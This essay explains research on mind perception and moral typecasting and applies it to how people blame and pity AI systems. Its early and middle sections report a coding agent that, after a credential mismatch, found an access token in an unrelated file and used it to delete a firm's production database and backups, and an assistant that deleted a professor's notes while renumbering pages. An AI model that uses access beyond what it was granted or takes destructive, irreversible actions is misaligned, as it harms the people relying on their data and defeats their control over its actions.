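# How people assign blame and sympathy to AI: mind perception and moral typecasting

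## Perceived minds, moral roles and reactive attitudes

Mind perception is the judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. People make this judgement about one another, and also about babies, pets, companies, gods and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Psychologists became interested in it partly because it seems to influence moral judgement. People tend to blame something more readily if they think it can act on purpose, and to feel sorry for it more readily if they think it can suffer. AI systems are an awkward case because people are generally more willing to believe that machines can plan than that they can feel.

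In April 2026, one such system deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The system was Cursor, a coding agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions), running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the agent met a credential mismatch during a routine task, searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and the backups stored with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some had no records for people who had come to pick up a car. When Jer Crane, the founder,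 asked the agent to explain, it produced a text that reads like a confession. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, points out that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable. Railway later restored the data.

Suppose an employee of a firm like this one has lost a week's work. She is furious with the agent and tells it so. That evening the firm shuts it down for good, and nobody in the office feels sorry for it. Both reactions look ordinary, but the combination is odd, because people who are angry with the agent treat it as something that ought to have done better, while people who feel nothing when it is shut down treat it as something with nothing to lose. This raises the question of how much of a mind people see in it, and what kind.

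In real cases, anger tends to be spread across more targets than the employee's was. In Landymore's report, Crane was angry that the deletion went through without any confirmation step. He wrote that the story was not about "one bad agent" and blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards. Later in 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish reality show vanished from a production company's server. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, newspaper sources pointed to an AI agent, while the broadcaster's programme director attributed the loss to human factors and a failed backup, without ruling out AI involvement.

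### The 2007 survey

Psychologists usually describe a perceived mind in terms of agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure or fear. Both terms come from a web survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*.

Survey respondents read short descriptions of 13 characters: a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman who works in advertising, a male accountant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a woman who had recently died, a frog, a pet spaniel, a wild chimpanzee, God, a robot and themselves. The survey described the robot, Kismet, as one of a new class of "sociable" robots that could pick up social signals and respond with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble.

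Each respondent chose a survey, and each survey covered a single topic. Eighteen of the surveys were about mental capacities, such as hunger or self-control. The pain survey, for example, showed two characters side by side and asked which was more capable of feeling physical or emotional pain, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Each survey paired all 13 characters with one another, for a total of 78 pairs. The average of a character's twelve comparisons gave its standing on that capacity relative to the others.

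People started roughly 3,400 surveys and finished 2,399, which the team analysed. The 2,399 are surveys rather than people, because one person could take several. The sample was large but not representative of the general population. Respondents arrived through links on psychology sites. They were 64% female and 78% white, 70% identified as Christian, and their average age was 30.

At this point every character had 18 scores, and many of the scores moved together. A character that ranked high on fear also tended to rank high on pain. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying scales that reproduce such a pattern of correlations, and here two were enough. The correlation between a capacity and one of these scales is its loading. Gray and colleagues also rotated the scales, while keeping them at right angles, so that each capacity would load as far as possible on one and not on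 the other. Some of the loadings look like this:

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

The squared published loadings sum to about 17.3 out of a possible 18, so the two factors together account for about 96% of the variance in the ratings. The share is this high partly because the analysis used average ratings for 13 characters, which smooth out disagreements between individual respondents. Hunger loads clearly on one factor and self-control on the other, but consciousness, which one might have expected to go with feeling, loads almost equally on both.

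In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner describe how respondents rated characters on agency and experience. Respondents rated normal adults, including themselves, high on both. They saw the infant and the animals as having experience without much agency, and the fetus and the man in a vegetative state as having some experience and very little agency. They saw the dead woman as having neither, and the robot and God as agents with little capacity to feel.

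The contrast between the robot and the baby is why the survey became so useful for thinking about machines. Earlier proposals had ranked minds on a single scale, from a rock at the bottom to a human adult at the top. Such a scale can rank a robot and a baby, but it can't show that each seems to lack what the other has. Kismet, the robot in the survey, was very different from a program that writes code and deletes databases, so researchers have since had to measure separately how people rate newer systems.

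Weisman and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2017) reprinted on his blog, called it premature to conclude that there are only two dimensions. In four studies they found three clusters of capacities, related to the body, the heart and the mind, each of which mixed elements of experience and agency. Comparing a frog with God shows how people tell creatures apart, which need not be how they divide up mental life. Placing machines among people and animals is mostly a matter of telling them apart, so the two-part scheme holds up fairly well for that purpose. But the three-part result shows that "experience" groups hunger with pride, and someone might deny a machine one more firmly than the other.

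People also differ in how they perceive minds. The 2007 team split respondents by nine traits, such as age, religious belief and dog ownership, and checked whether the two groups for each trait placed each character differently. Of 234 checks, 23 were statistically significant, where chance would produce about a dozen at the usual 5% threshold. Republicans, for instance, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. These differences were small, and most groups seem to have viewed the characters in broadly the same way.

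### Moral agents and moral patients

Six more surveys asked for personal judgements about the same characters, and two of these connect perceived minds to morality. One asked respondents to imagine that two characters had both caused a person's death and to judge which deserved punishment more. Another asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm if forced to harm one. Gray and Wegner report that deserved punishment correlated significantly more strongly with agency than with experience, while reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience than with agency.

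The result is suggestive but rather thin. Each correlation is based on 13 data points, which include entities as different as a frog and God. Some other difference between adults and frogs, for example, could explain part of each correlation. These correlations also can't establish that people would blame a given machine more if it seemed a little more capable of planning. Testing that would require experiments that vary only the machine's apparent mind.

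Still, the two correlations line up with an old distinction in moral philosophy between moral agency and moral patiency. Gray and Wegner define moral agency as the capacity to do right or wrong, and so to earn blame or praise. They define moral patiency as the capacity to be a target of right or wrong, and so to be a victim or a beneficiary. In their example, theft requires both a thief, since otherwise the missing object is merely lost, and someone who suffers from the loss, since otherwise the taker has merely acquired something.

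Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that agency qualifies an entity as a moral agent and experience qualifies it as a moral patient. This is the strongest form of the link between perceived minds and moral roles. A normal adult is both agent and patient. A puppy is only a patient, so people protect it from harm but do not blame it for injustice. A corporation is mainly an agent, with responsibilities but few rights. Because the terms are easily confused, it helps to use "agency" for the perceived capacity to plan and act and "moral agency" for the perceived capacity to do wrong. For example, a chess program plans very well, but hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the player it beats.

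Both moral capacities are matters of degree. An adult has more moral agency than a child, and people hold the adult responsible more often; a child is more vulnerable, and so has more moral patiency. Likewise, people can blame a machine a little without blaming it as much as they would a person. Gray and Wegner add the hypothesis of moral typecasting, that seeing more of one capacity leads people to see less of the other. Even without that hypothesis, the 2007 map offers a simple explanation of why the furious employee blamed the agent and didn't pity it. The agent's search for a token and use of it looked like agency, while nothing it did looked like feeling.

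### Resentment and the objective stance

The employee also felt angry, and a survey question about deserved punishment does not fully capture her anger. The standard account of such anger comes from *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a philosopher's lecture on free will. Strawson starts from how much people mind about others' attitudes towards them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will feel a certain kind of resentment only if he acted out of contempt. Similarly, gratitude for a benefit depends on whether the person who provided it acted out of goodwill. Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes because they react to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show. They also have third-party versions, such as indignation, which is roughly resentment on somebody else's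 behalf.

Two kinds of plea can soften resentment. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" excuse an act. Someone who makes these pleas still treats the person as one who can be expected to show goodwill, and claims only that this injury did not come from a lack of it. Someone who says "he's only a child" instead presents the person as outside ordinary adult relationships. In such cases people tend to move from what Strawson calls the participant attitude, in which they deal with someone as a party to a relationship, to the objective attitude (now more often called the objective stance), in which they see the other as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or anger.

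Strawson admits that the contrast is crude. The stances are opposed but can coexist. Parents move between them with young children, and anybody may look at a normal adult objectively for a while, as a relief from the strains of involvement. He was writing about human beings, but his list of emotions helps clarify the data-deletion case. The employee's anger belongs to the participant stance, and the decision to shut the agent down, if it is just a matter of removing a faulty tool, belongs to the objective one. Since people can feel pity in either stance, a shift to the objective one cannot by itself explain why nobody is sorry for the agent, and the low rating for experience is still needed as an explanation. The anger is also puzzling, because it is unclear what ill will or indifference it is a response to. Crane said that the deletion was not malicious, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup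 Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. In his view, the AI had misjudged its task and acted with too much autonomy, and people often accept that sort of misjudgement as an excuse when another person makes it.

### Whether people blame machines, and whether they should

Later in 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus, which he recovered from Dropbox. He typed "WTF!!!!". Claude's reply, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, included "You're right to be angry" and attributed the deletion to "my own carelessness".

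That short reply combines two claims, that Baude was angry and that he was right to be. The first is a fact about Baude, and psychologists can investigate claims of that kind by asking people to rate blame or by watching what they do. The second depends on whether a program can be careless in the sense that makes anger fitting, which is a question for moral philosophy and partly for law. An answer to one does not settle the other, because people might blame a system that deserves no blame, or feel nothing for a system that could in fact suffer. Gray and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2012 article. In their theory, moral judgement requires people to perceive an agent and a sufferer, but neither mind has to exist.

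Strawson thought there was a limit to how far we can question whether reactive attitudes are rational. He argued that human beings cannot give up these attitudes altogether, and that the commitment to them is part of the framework of human life. But he allowed that particular cases can be reviewed within that framework. Anger at software looks like one of those cases. A person can belong to the human community without resenting a coding agent, so whether it is rational to hold reactive attitudes towards machines remains an open question, even if Strawson was right to close that question for people.

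Most research on blame and sympathy for AI concerns what people do, and even that is hard to infer from what they say. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* included a public comment that the important thing was that Claude had learned a lesson and was very sorry. The commenter was probably joking, but that would be difficult to tell from a questionnaire answer on a seven-point scale, which doesn't record tone of voice.

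## The typecasting account of blame and victimhood

The 2007 survey explains the furious employee's blame and her lack of pity separately, which implies that blaming a machine should not change how much anyone pities it. Moral typecasting implies that blame should reduce pity, because seeing something as a wrongdoer makes it harder to see as a victim. Gray and Wegner proposed this about humans. None of the seven studies they published in 2009 involved a machine, although they mention that some philosophers count robots and computers as moral agents in a limited way.

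### From a role to a reputation

The argument begins with the two roles in a moral act, agent and patient, and each party to an act normally has only one of them. In a mugging, the mugger is the agent and the person robbed is the patient. Gray and Wegner contrast this with liking, which can be mutual. Moral acts are more like dominance, because if Ann dominates Bob, then Bob doesn't dominate Ann.

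The argument so far is close to a matter of definition, but the next step is a much bolder claim about psychology. On this account, people treat the role of wrongdoer or victim as part of the person and expect it to carry over to other situations. A man who has cheated a colleague will then seem to feel less pain when he trips on the pavement, although cheating doesn't affect how much a fall hurts. Logic doesn't require this carry-over, since most adults do wrong on some days and are wronged on others, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

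Gray and Wegner make the idea plausible with familiar figures. It is hard to hold Tiny Tim, the disabled child in *A Christmas Carol*, responsible for much, and hard to picture Hitler or Gandhi as vulnerable. They also mention older findings that typecasting might unify. For example, people readily help a victim of circumstances but not someone who caused his own troubles, and they hold sick people less responsible for what they do. These findings fit typecasting, but they also have ordinary explanations, such as the fact that illness actually limits what a person can control.

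On this account, anyone seen in one role should seem to lack the mental capacities that go with the other, so wrongdoers should seem less sensitive to pain and victims less blameworthy. Anyone paired with a strong example of one role should also be seen more in the other role.

### The 2009 studies

The researchers asked people on and around a city campus, in dining halls, shopping centres and train stations, to fill in short questionnaires. In Study 1a, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants rated Sam's responsibility, how intentional his behaviour was and how much pain Roger felt on seven-point scales.

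Klein and colleagues (2018), who repeated this study in *Many Labs 2*, give the original averages. Participants rated the adult as more responsible than the child (5.29 against 3.86) and as acting more intentionally (4.05 against 3.07). They also thought the cut leg hurt the adult less than the child (4.63 against 5.76). We would expect these differences even without a theory of moral roles, since small children have less self-control and people generally think they are easier to hurt.

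Study 1b is harder to explain that way. Sixty people read about either Chris, an ordinary man in his twenties, or Matthew, a man with a severe intellectual disability. In both versions, the man killed someone and stole a painting on a mafia boss's orders, and defused a bomb and rescued hostages on a police sergeant's orders. The orders were meant to keep responsibility ratings from bunching at the top of the scale. On average, participants rated Matthew lower than Chris for responsibility and intention (4.25 against 5.54) but higher for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure (5.83 against 4.28). Nothing in Matthew's description suggested keener senses, while Chris's mentioned happy and sad memories. The pattern was the same for good and bad acts, so Matthew got less praise as well as less blame.

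Children and people with disabilities have less moral agency than most adults. To find out what happens when people have more, the researchers asked 38 participants in Study 2 about 14 targets. Three were admired (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King), three were notorious (Hitler, Osama bin Laden and the serial killer Ted Bundy), three were likely to be seen as victims (such as an orphan), and five were neutral (including Britney Spears and a radiology technician). Participants imagined each target stepping barefoot on a piece of glass and circled one of a row of increasingly pained faces. They also rated how much blame or praise each target deserved in life, from 1 (extreme blame) to 7 (extreme praise). The researchers counted only the rating's distance from the midpoint, so Hitler and Mother Teresa could both score the maximum of three.

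Across the 14 targets, this measure of moral agency correlated with pain at −.67. The correlation was −.64 without the villains and −.66 without the saints. In a second version, participants guessed how long each person could keep a hand in iced water, and moral agency correlated with sensitivity at −.78. Saints and villains both seemed tough. But a correlation across 14 famous and unfamous people has the same weakness as the 13 data points from 2007. A participant might simply think that a monk who meditates for hours a day can tolerate more pain than a singer.

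To deal with this, the next studies used two fictional men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed in only one respect. Participants compared them on a scale from 1 to 7, with "definitely Michael" at one end, "definitely Jeffrey" at the other, and "can't decide" at 4. Ratings could therefore differ from the midpoint by at most three points.

| What set the two men apart | What participants then compared | Average shift from the midpoint |
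|---|---|---|
| One was genetically more sensitive to pain | Responsibility for a car they stole together | 0.41 towards the less sensitive man |
| One led a walkout against a boss who wanted to scrap green policies | Pain from spilt coffee | 0.84 towards the follower |
| One led a move to pollute for profit | Pain from spilt coffee | 0.36 towards the follower |
| One got the other to leave a restaurant without paying | Pain from a fall | 0.53 towards the man he persuaded |
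| One got the other to book certain flights | Pain from a fall | 0.09, no reliable difference |
| One hid cocaine in the other's desk and got him fired | Blame for short-changing a waitress | 0.24 towards the man who hid it |
| One hid cocaine in the other's desk and got him fired | Pain from a fall | 0.27 towards the man who lost his job |

The restaurant and the flights belong to the same experiment, Study 4a, which had 103 participants and was designed to separate moral agency from agency in general. Participants thought the persuader acted more intentionally than his companion in both stories, and to about the same degree. But only the persuader who dodged the bill seemed to them to feel less pain.

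Study 4b separated the two kinds of agency more sharply. Michael was now the head of a software company who had worked his way up from the mail room, and Jeffrey was a nursing-home worker who was secretly a psychopath and enjoyed hurting people and animals. One group of 30 rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. Another group of 35 was told that a murderer was on the loose, and they thought Michael was more likely to be the victim. This result fits typecasting, but people might also see a rich executive as a more tempting target, so Study 4a is better evidence.

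Study 5 directly tests whether a man who framed his colleague by planting cocaine seems less sensitive in a later, unrelated incident. The 101 participants did see him as less sensitive, but by only about a quarter of a point. The blame result could easily be explained another way, because someone who plants drugs on a colleague is probably dishonest in general, which makes his cheating of a waitress look more deliberate. It is much less clear how dishonesty would explain why he seemed less sensitive to a grazed hand.

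In Study 7, 83 people imagined dividing three tablets between two people at a time. In one version the tablets caused a few minutes of pain, and in another they caused pleasure. The seven recipients, who made 21 pairs, were Ted Bundy, the Dalai Lama, Mother Teresa, a teacher, a radiology technician, an orphan and a victim of date rape. Participants gave the most pain to Bundy, followed by the two admired figures, the neutral people and then the victims. One participant explained the Dalai Lama's share by saying, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain." The order was reversed for pleasure.

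This result counts against the simpler idea that people want the bad to suffer and the good to prosper. But the instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which encouraged them to divide the tablets on that basis. Participants may also have thought that Mother Teresa would have volunteered to take them.

### How independent dimensions can be opposed

The 2007 analysis kept the agency and experience axes at right angles, so the two factors were uncorrelated across the 13 characters. This seems to contradict an inverse relation, and Gray and Wegner address the problem by rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

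If A is a character's agency score and E is its experience score, each measured from the average, then the rotated axes are M = (A + E)/√2 and D = (A − E)/√2. M measures overall mind, and D measures agency relative to experience. To illustrate with invented scores, an adult with 1 on both original scales gets 1.4 on M and 0 on D. A robot with 1 for agency and −1 for experience gets 0 on M and 1.4 on D. A baby with the opposite scores also gets 0 on M, but −1.4 on D. The robot and the baby therefore have equal overall mind but are at opposite ends of D. A dead person, with −1 on both original scales, is at the bottom of M.

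These four characters also show why the original scales can be uncorrelated. The adult is high on both scales and the dead person is low on both, which raises the correlation, while the robot and the baby lower it by the same amount. But among characters with the same overall amount of mind, the sum of A and E is fixed, so any gain in agency comes with an equal loss of experience. Agency and experience can therefore be inversely related within such a group even when they are uncorrelated across the whole map.

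The rotation removes a contradiction but adds no evidence, because a two-factor solution fits the ratings equally well after a 45-degree rotation. The geometry also doesn't determine how people's views change when they learn something new about a character. If they learn that someone has done wrong, typecasting implies that they move him along D, towards agency and away from experience. But they could instead move him up M, crediting him with more of both. Similarly, a person impressed by an AI system's planning may see it as less able to feel, or may start to think it has more of a mind altogether, including feelings.

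### Supplying the missing party

Typecasting is part of a broader theory, dyadic morality, which holds that people understand wrongdoing through a mental template of two minds, one that intends harm and one that suffers it. Gray and colleagues compare moral judgement without a second party to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, with the other player missing. People tend to fill in the missing party, looking for a culprit when they see a victim and for a victim when they see a culprit, which is called dyadic completion. Gray and colleagues suggest that the template can help explain belief in God, presumably because famine and disease produce victims without an obvious human culprit.

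Dyadic completion is easy to confuse with typecasting because both come from the same template. In typecasting, once people see a party in one role, they don't see that party in the other, whereas dyadic completion means they assign the vacant role to the other party.

Study 6 ("The Phantom Dyad") of Gray and Wegner's 2009 paper tested completion with 76 people, using a story about a science teacher called David. In half the cases David shared a train cabin with a decorated Red Cross pilot, and in the other half with a frightened 11-year-old orphan. Terrorists boarded the train and decided to torture everyone, and the passengers later overthrew them. Participants rated David as more responsible for the revolt when he was with the orphan (2.46 on a four-point scale) than with the pilot (2.07), and as more sensitive to torture when he was with the pilot (2.07) than with the orphan (1.54). David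 had done nothing to or for either companion, so participants seem to have given him a role just because of who he was with. But almost any adult looks tough beside an orphan. Gray and Wegner themselves call the result a contrast effect, and it doesn't show that participants had a moral template in mind.

Evidence for the wider theory comes from people who perceive minds unusually. In a survey that Gray and colleagues describe, people with more autistic traits credited adults with less agency but perceived experience normally, while people with more psychopathic traits saw less experience in adults, children and animals. Other researchers found matching differences in moral judgement. Adults with a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome blamed others unusually heavily for accidental harm, and volunteers judged more by consequences and less by intentions while magnetic pulses disrupted a brain region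 involved in thinking about minds. These findings support a connection between perceived agency and judgements of culprits, and between perceived experience and concern for victims, but they do not test whether seeing someone as a culprit prevents people from also seeing them as a victim, or the reverse.

### Predictions for machines

If people see an AI system as able to act but not to feel, the theory predicts that they will blame it when it harms someone, partly because they see it as an agent and partly because seeing a victim leads them to look for a culprit. PocketOS's customers, who stood at a rental counter with no record of their bookings, were the victims, and the coding agent came closest to being the culprit.

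Typecasting should start only when something appears to do good or harm, so planning ability alone should not be enough. The persuader who booked flights seemed as sensitive as his companion, so a navigation system should not seem less able to suffer just because it plans excellent routes.

The theory also predicts little sympathy for the machine, but the machine's low rating for experience is enough to predict this without typecasting. Typecasting adds the prediction that sympathy should fall further once the machine has done wrong. Gray and Wegner expect anger at a wrongdoer to leave little room for sympathy: "There will be little sympathy for the devil." To test this with machines, researchers would have to compare sympathy for the same machine with and without a misdeed. They would also need a machine that gets some sympathy to begin with. If participants are already sure that a database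 agent feels nothing, a misdeed cannot lower their estimate of its feelings, and the experiment would find no effect whether or not typecasting is true. A companion robot that whimpers when somebody hits it would make a better subject.

The reverse prediction may be more useful. In the car-theft study, participants assigned more responsibility to the man who was less sensitive to pain. If the same holds for machines, people would blame a chatbot that seems to have feelings less than one that seems to have none for the same harm. They would also be more lenient when a chatbot gives bad advice if they had just watched a user torment it. These predictions are risky, since one could easily expect people to blame a machine more if it seems to feel, because it seems closer to a person.

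If completion occurs, a person near a machine that has done harm should look more like a victim, even if they suffered none of the harm. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, did suffer harm, so on this account he should have seemed less to blame for letting an agent near his live systems.

Using the 2009 findings to explain blame and sympathy towards AI stretches them in two ways, from people to machines and from judgements to feelings. Nearly everything Gray and Wegner measured was a judgement about pain, blame or responsibility. A participant's judgement that a villain feels slightly less pain from spilt coffee, for example, doesn't show how sorry the participant feels for him. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that their studies leave open how such perceptions affect emotions and behaviour.

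### Wrongs without a victim

The philosopher Adam Arico objected in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) that the dyadic definition of morality is too narrow and that the data support the hypothesis less than Gray and Wegner claim. Some cases fit the definition poorly. A man who ruins his own health is both the doer and the sufferer. Someone who breaks a promise to a dead friend wrongs a person who can no longer suffer, if he wrongs anyone. If people condemn such acts without seeing both a doer and a separate sufferer, then "one act, two roles" is a weaker basis for inferring "one person, one role".

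Gray and Wegner grant that people can harm themselves, but regard acts between two people as the typical case. Gray and colleagues expand on this reply in the 2012 article, treating the pair of agent and sufferer as a template that exceptions don't refute. Most people, for example, think of a dog as a furry animal that barks, even though a basenji is a dog that doesn't bark. They add that people tend to perceive some suffering even in acts that look harmless to an outsider, such as violations of purity.

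The reply answers the objection that the theory is too narrow, because a template can have exceptions, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If someone condemns a chatbot for writing a racist joke that no one will ever read, a defender of the theory can always say that the person is imagining a victim. Researchers would have to ask people about victims separately and find out whether they stop condemning the act when they no longer imagine one.

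Gray and Wegner themselves raise some of the doubts about the data. They used direct comparisons ("who felt more pain?") partly because, in pretests, some of the effects were harder to see without them. Someone who has to choose between two otherwise identical men will use the only difference between them, but may never think of it when judging one man alone. Participants could also often guess what the researchers were looking for. Gray and Wegner reply that such guessing can't easily explain the less obvious findings, since nobody would feel pressed to give pain to Mother Teresa. That reply is fair for the tablets, but less so for the comparisons between Michael and Jeffrey. The use of comparisons matters for machines because people who are angry at a coding agent seldom have a second, innocent agent to compare it with.

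### Wrongdoers with less agency

Mansur Khamitov, Jeff Rotman and Jared Piazza raised a different problem for typecasting in *Perceiving the Agency of Harmful Agents* (2016). In six studies, people attributed less agency to harmful agents than to agents who had done no harm. Typecasting would predict the opposite, because it holds that people see a villain as a clear example of an agent. The finding fits better with dehumanisation, in which people deny mental capacities to those they condemn or mistreat.

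A defender of the account can distinguish agency from moral agency. The psychopath in Study 4b seemed less determined and less powerful than the chief executive, but more capable of evil. People may likewise think a criminal has poor self-control and still blame him severely. This distinction preserves the inverse relation between blame and perceived sensitivity, but it weakens the link between the map of minds and the moral roles. If blame can rise while perceived planning and self-control fall, blameworthiness is not simply a matter of high perceived agency.

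For machines, it matters whether a study measures perceived agency before or after an accident. People may rate a coding agent as a capable planner beforehand. After it deletes a database, they may well call it stupid and rate its agency lower while blaming it more. A study that measures agency only afterwards could find that more blame goes with lower perceived agency, even if people blamed the machine only because it had seemed competent earlier.

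Dehumanisation can also explain a lack of sympathy. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had eaten beef jerky credited cows with less of a mind than people who had eaten cashews did. They also cite a study of prison staff in which executioners dehumanised inmates more than guards and support workers did. In both cases, denying the victim a mind seems to serve the person who does the harm. If a firm's employees see no feeling in an agent they have just shut down, typecasting may be responsible, but the employees may also prefer to think they did nothing cruel. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people who had no part in the shutdown whether the agent could feel.

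### Small samples and one large replication

Most of the 2009 studies had between 30 and about 100 participants, and several results that matter for the argument are barely significant. The p-values are roughly .03 to .04 for the lower sensitivity of the man who led the move to pollute, the difference between dodging a bill and booking flights, and the framed man's greater pain. Studies this small often miss small effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

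*Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published findings, including Study 1a, with thousands of participants each. Among 8,002 people, the gap in responsibility between adult and child was 0.95 standard deviations, slightly more than the original 0.80. The gap in intention was 0.50 (originally 0.53), and the gap in pain was 0.62 (originally 0.85). Study 1a held up comparatively well, since several other effects in the project disappeared.

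However, the replication supports the least distinctive part of the theory. It compared an adult with a baby (the 2009 paper gives the child's age as five) and did not vary anyone's moral record. In both versions of the story, one of the pair hurt the other, so the adult's victim was always a baby, which could explain part of the adult's extra responsibility. The design also did not test whether a person who has had one role keeps it on a later occasion.

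A broader replication was in preparation by 2020. In a University of Hong Kong poster, *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao criticised the original studies for their small samples and reliance on single rating items, and planned extra conditions to test whether typecasting works equally for good and bad acts. The complaint about sample size is the serious one, since Study 1a produced much the same result when thousands of people answered the same kind of single items. The poster also overlooks *Many Labs 2* in claiming that nobody had yet replicated the 2009 work.

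In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan before any data are collected, so it cannot reject the paper for disappointing results. Xiao announced three studies with five parts in an abstract for *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*. The abstract left the results blank because data collection would begin after provisional acceptance. No outcome seems to have appeared since. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists *Many Labs 2* as the only replication of Gray and Wegner. The prediction that people will be especially cold towards guilty machines depends on the claim that a wrongdoer comes to seem less able to suffer. The evidence for that claim therefore still comes mainly from the small samples of 2009.

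## Two rival accounts of why people blame machines

If typecasting is right, people should blame a machine less when they think it can suffer. The whole-mind account instead holds that blame rises with perceived feeling as well as perceived agency, since there seems little point in reproaching something that feels nothing. The cause-and-duty account holds that blame depends on causation, intention, obligation and the ability to prevent harm, so a machine needs only a fairly simple mind to be blamed. On this account, the machine's feelings might make no difference, because they have no obvious bearing on who deleted PocketOS's data or who should have prevented it.

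### Why a culprit might need feelings

Support for the whole-mind account comes mainly from philosophers, who usually ask who deserves blame rather than whom people actually blame. Their arguments matter for psychology only if ordinary people share their assumptions.

One such assumption is that a culprit must understand what was wrong with the act. Jen Semler's *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) describes several philosophers who doubt that anything without feelings could do this. Carissa Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they lack sentience and so cannot respond to reasons. Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about red that sighted people do, but she can't grasp how the look of red affects someone's mood. Similarly, a coding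 agent might classify deleting customer data as forbidden without grasping why it matters to somebody stranded at a rental counter.

Semler thinks this requirement is too strict. A person who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief, and people think about others' pain without feeling it themselves. Research on psychopaths discussed in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) also suggests that people with no emotional response to others' distress can recognise moral violations and tell them apart. But psychopaths can feel pain themselves, so they are not a close match for a machine. The whole-mind account could be right even if Rodogno is wrong, as long as people believe something like his view when they decide whether to blame a machine.

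Another argument starts from what people do when they blame someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives as a paradigm case a wronged person who responds with resentment and a verbal rebuke. A rebuke needs someone to take it in. Malle and colleagues, whose theory is the main source of the rival account, describe a blamer who gets the offender's attention, points to the norm, listens to the offender's side and appeals to values they share. The offender then tries to repair the relationship, perhaps by apologising, making up for the loss or showing remorse, which is the part of the exchange that seems to require feeling.

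Machines can already produce the outward half of this exchange, as Claude did in its reply to William Baude. Semler discusses a similar dispute about whether corporations can do enough. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a corporation can have a working equivalent of guilt, in that it can believe it is responsible, examine its failures, compensate people and change its procedures. Semler accepts that this covers much, but not all, of what people want from guilt. Suppose a company spills oil because of how it is organised, and no individual is at fault. It can pay for the damage and review its safety rules, but people may still want someone to feel bad.

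### Punishment and the retribution gap

On the whole-mind account, a culprit must also be able to suffer a penalty. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, John Danaher (2016) describes retributive punishment as a harm or setback to interests that wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. If nothing can go badly for a coding agent, shutting it down may prevent further damage but does not punish it in this sense. Semler extends this idea, concluding that if a moral agent without consciousness had no welfare and no rights, we could permissibly destroy it for a wrong it hadn't committed, as long as this was useful.

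Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish somebody but nobody is a fitting target. When a drunk driver injures a pedestrian, the same person caused the injury, deserves blame, owes compensation and may go to prison. A highly autonomous robot can cause harm too, but it may lack the capacities that blame requires, and its makers may not have foreseen what it would do. Compensation is an easier problem, since the law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can cover the loss. But paying the victim doesn't satisfy a wish to see a wrongdoer punished.

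Danaher argues that people want retribution, citing evidence that they readily see agency behind events, punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match punishment to how serious and blameworthy the act was. Some people say they favour deterrence but choose punishments that fit retribution better. As robots do more work and cause more harm, he expects people to want retribution against the robots or whoever is responsible for them.

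Danaher doubts that either the robot or its makers will be a suitable target for retributive blame, which in his view requires someone who intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Robots may not have the relevant kind of beliefs, desires and intentions, and even a robot with a humanlike architecture might be insensitive to moral reasons. The makers of a system that learns may be unable to predict its behaviour, and a large team may share responsibility so widely that each member deserves very little blame. In the PocketOS case, a critic might fault Railway for allowing the deletion without confirmation, or PocketOS for leaving a powerful access token where an agent could find it. But by Danaher's standard, ordinary negligence would not justify retributive blame for either company.

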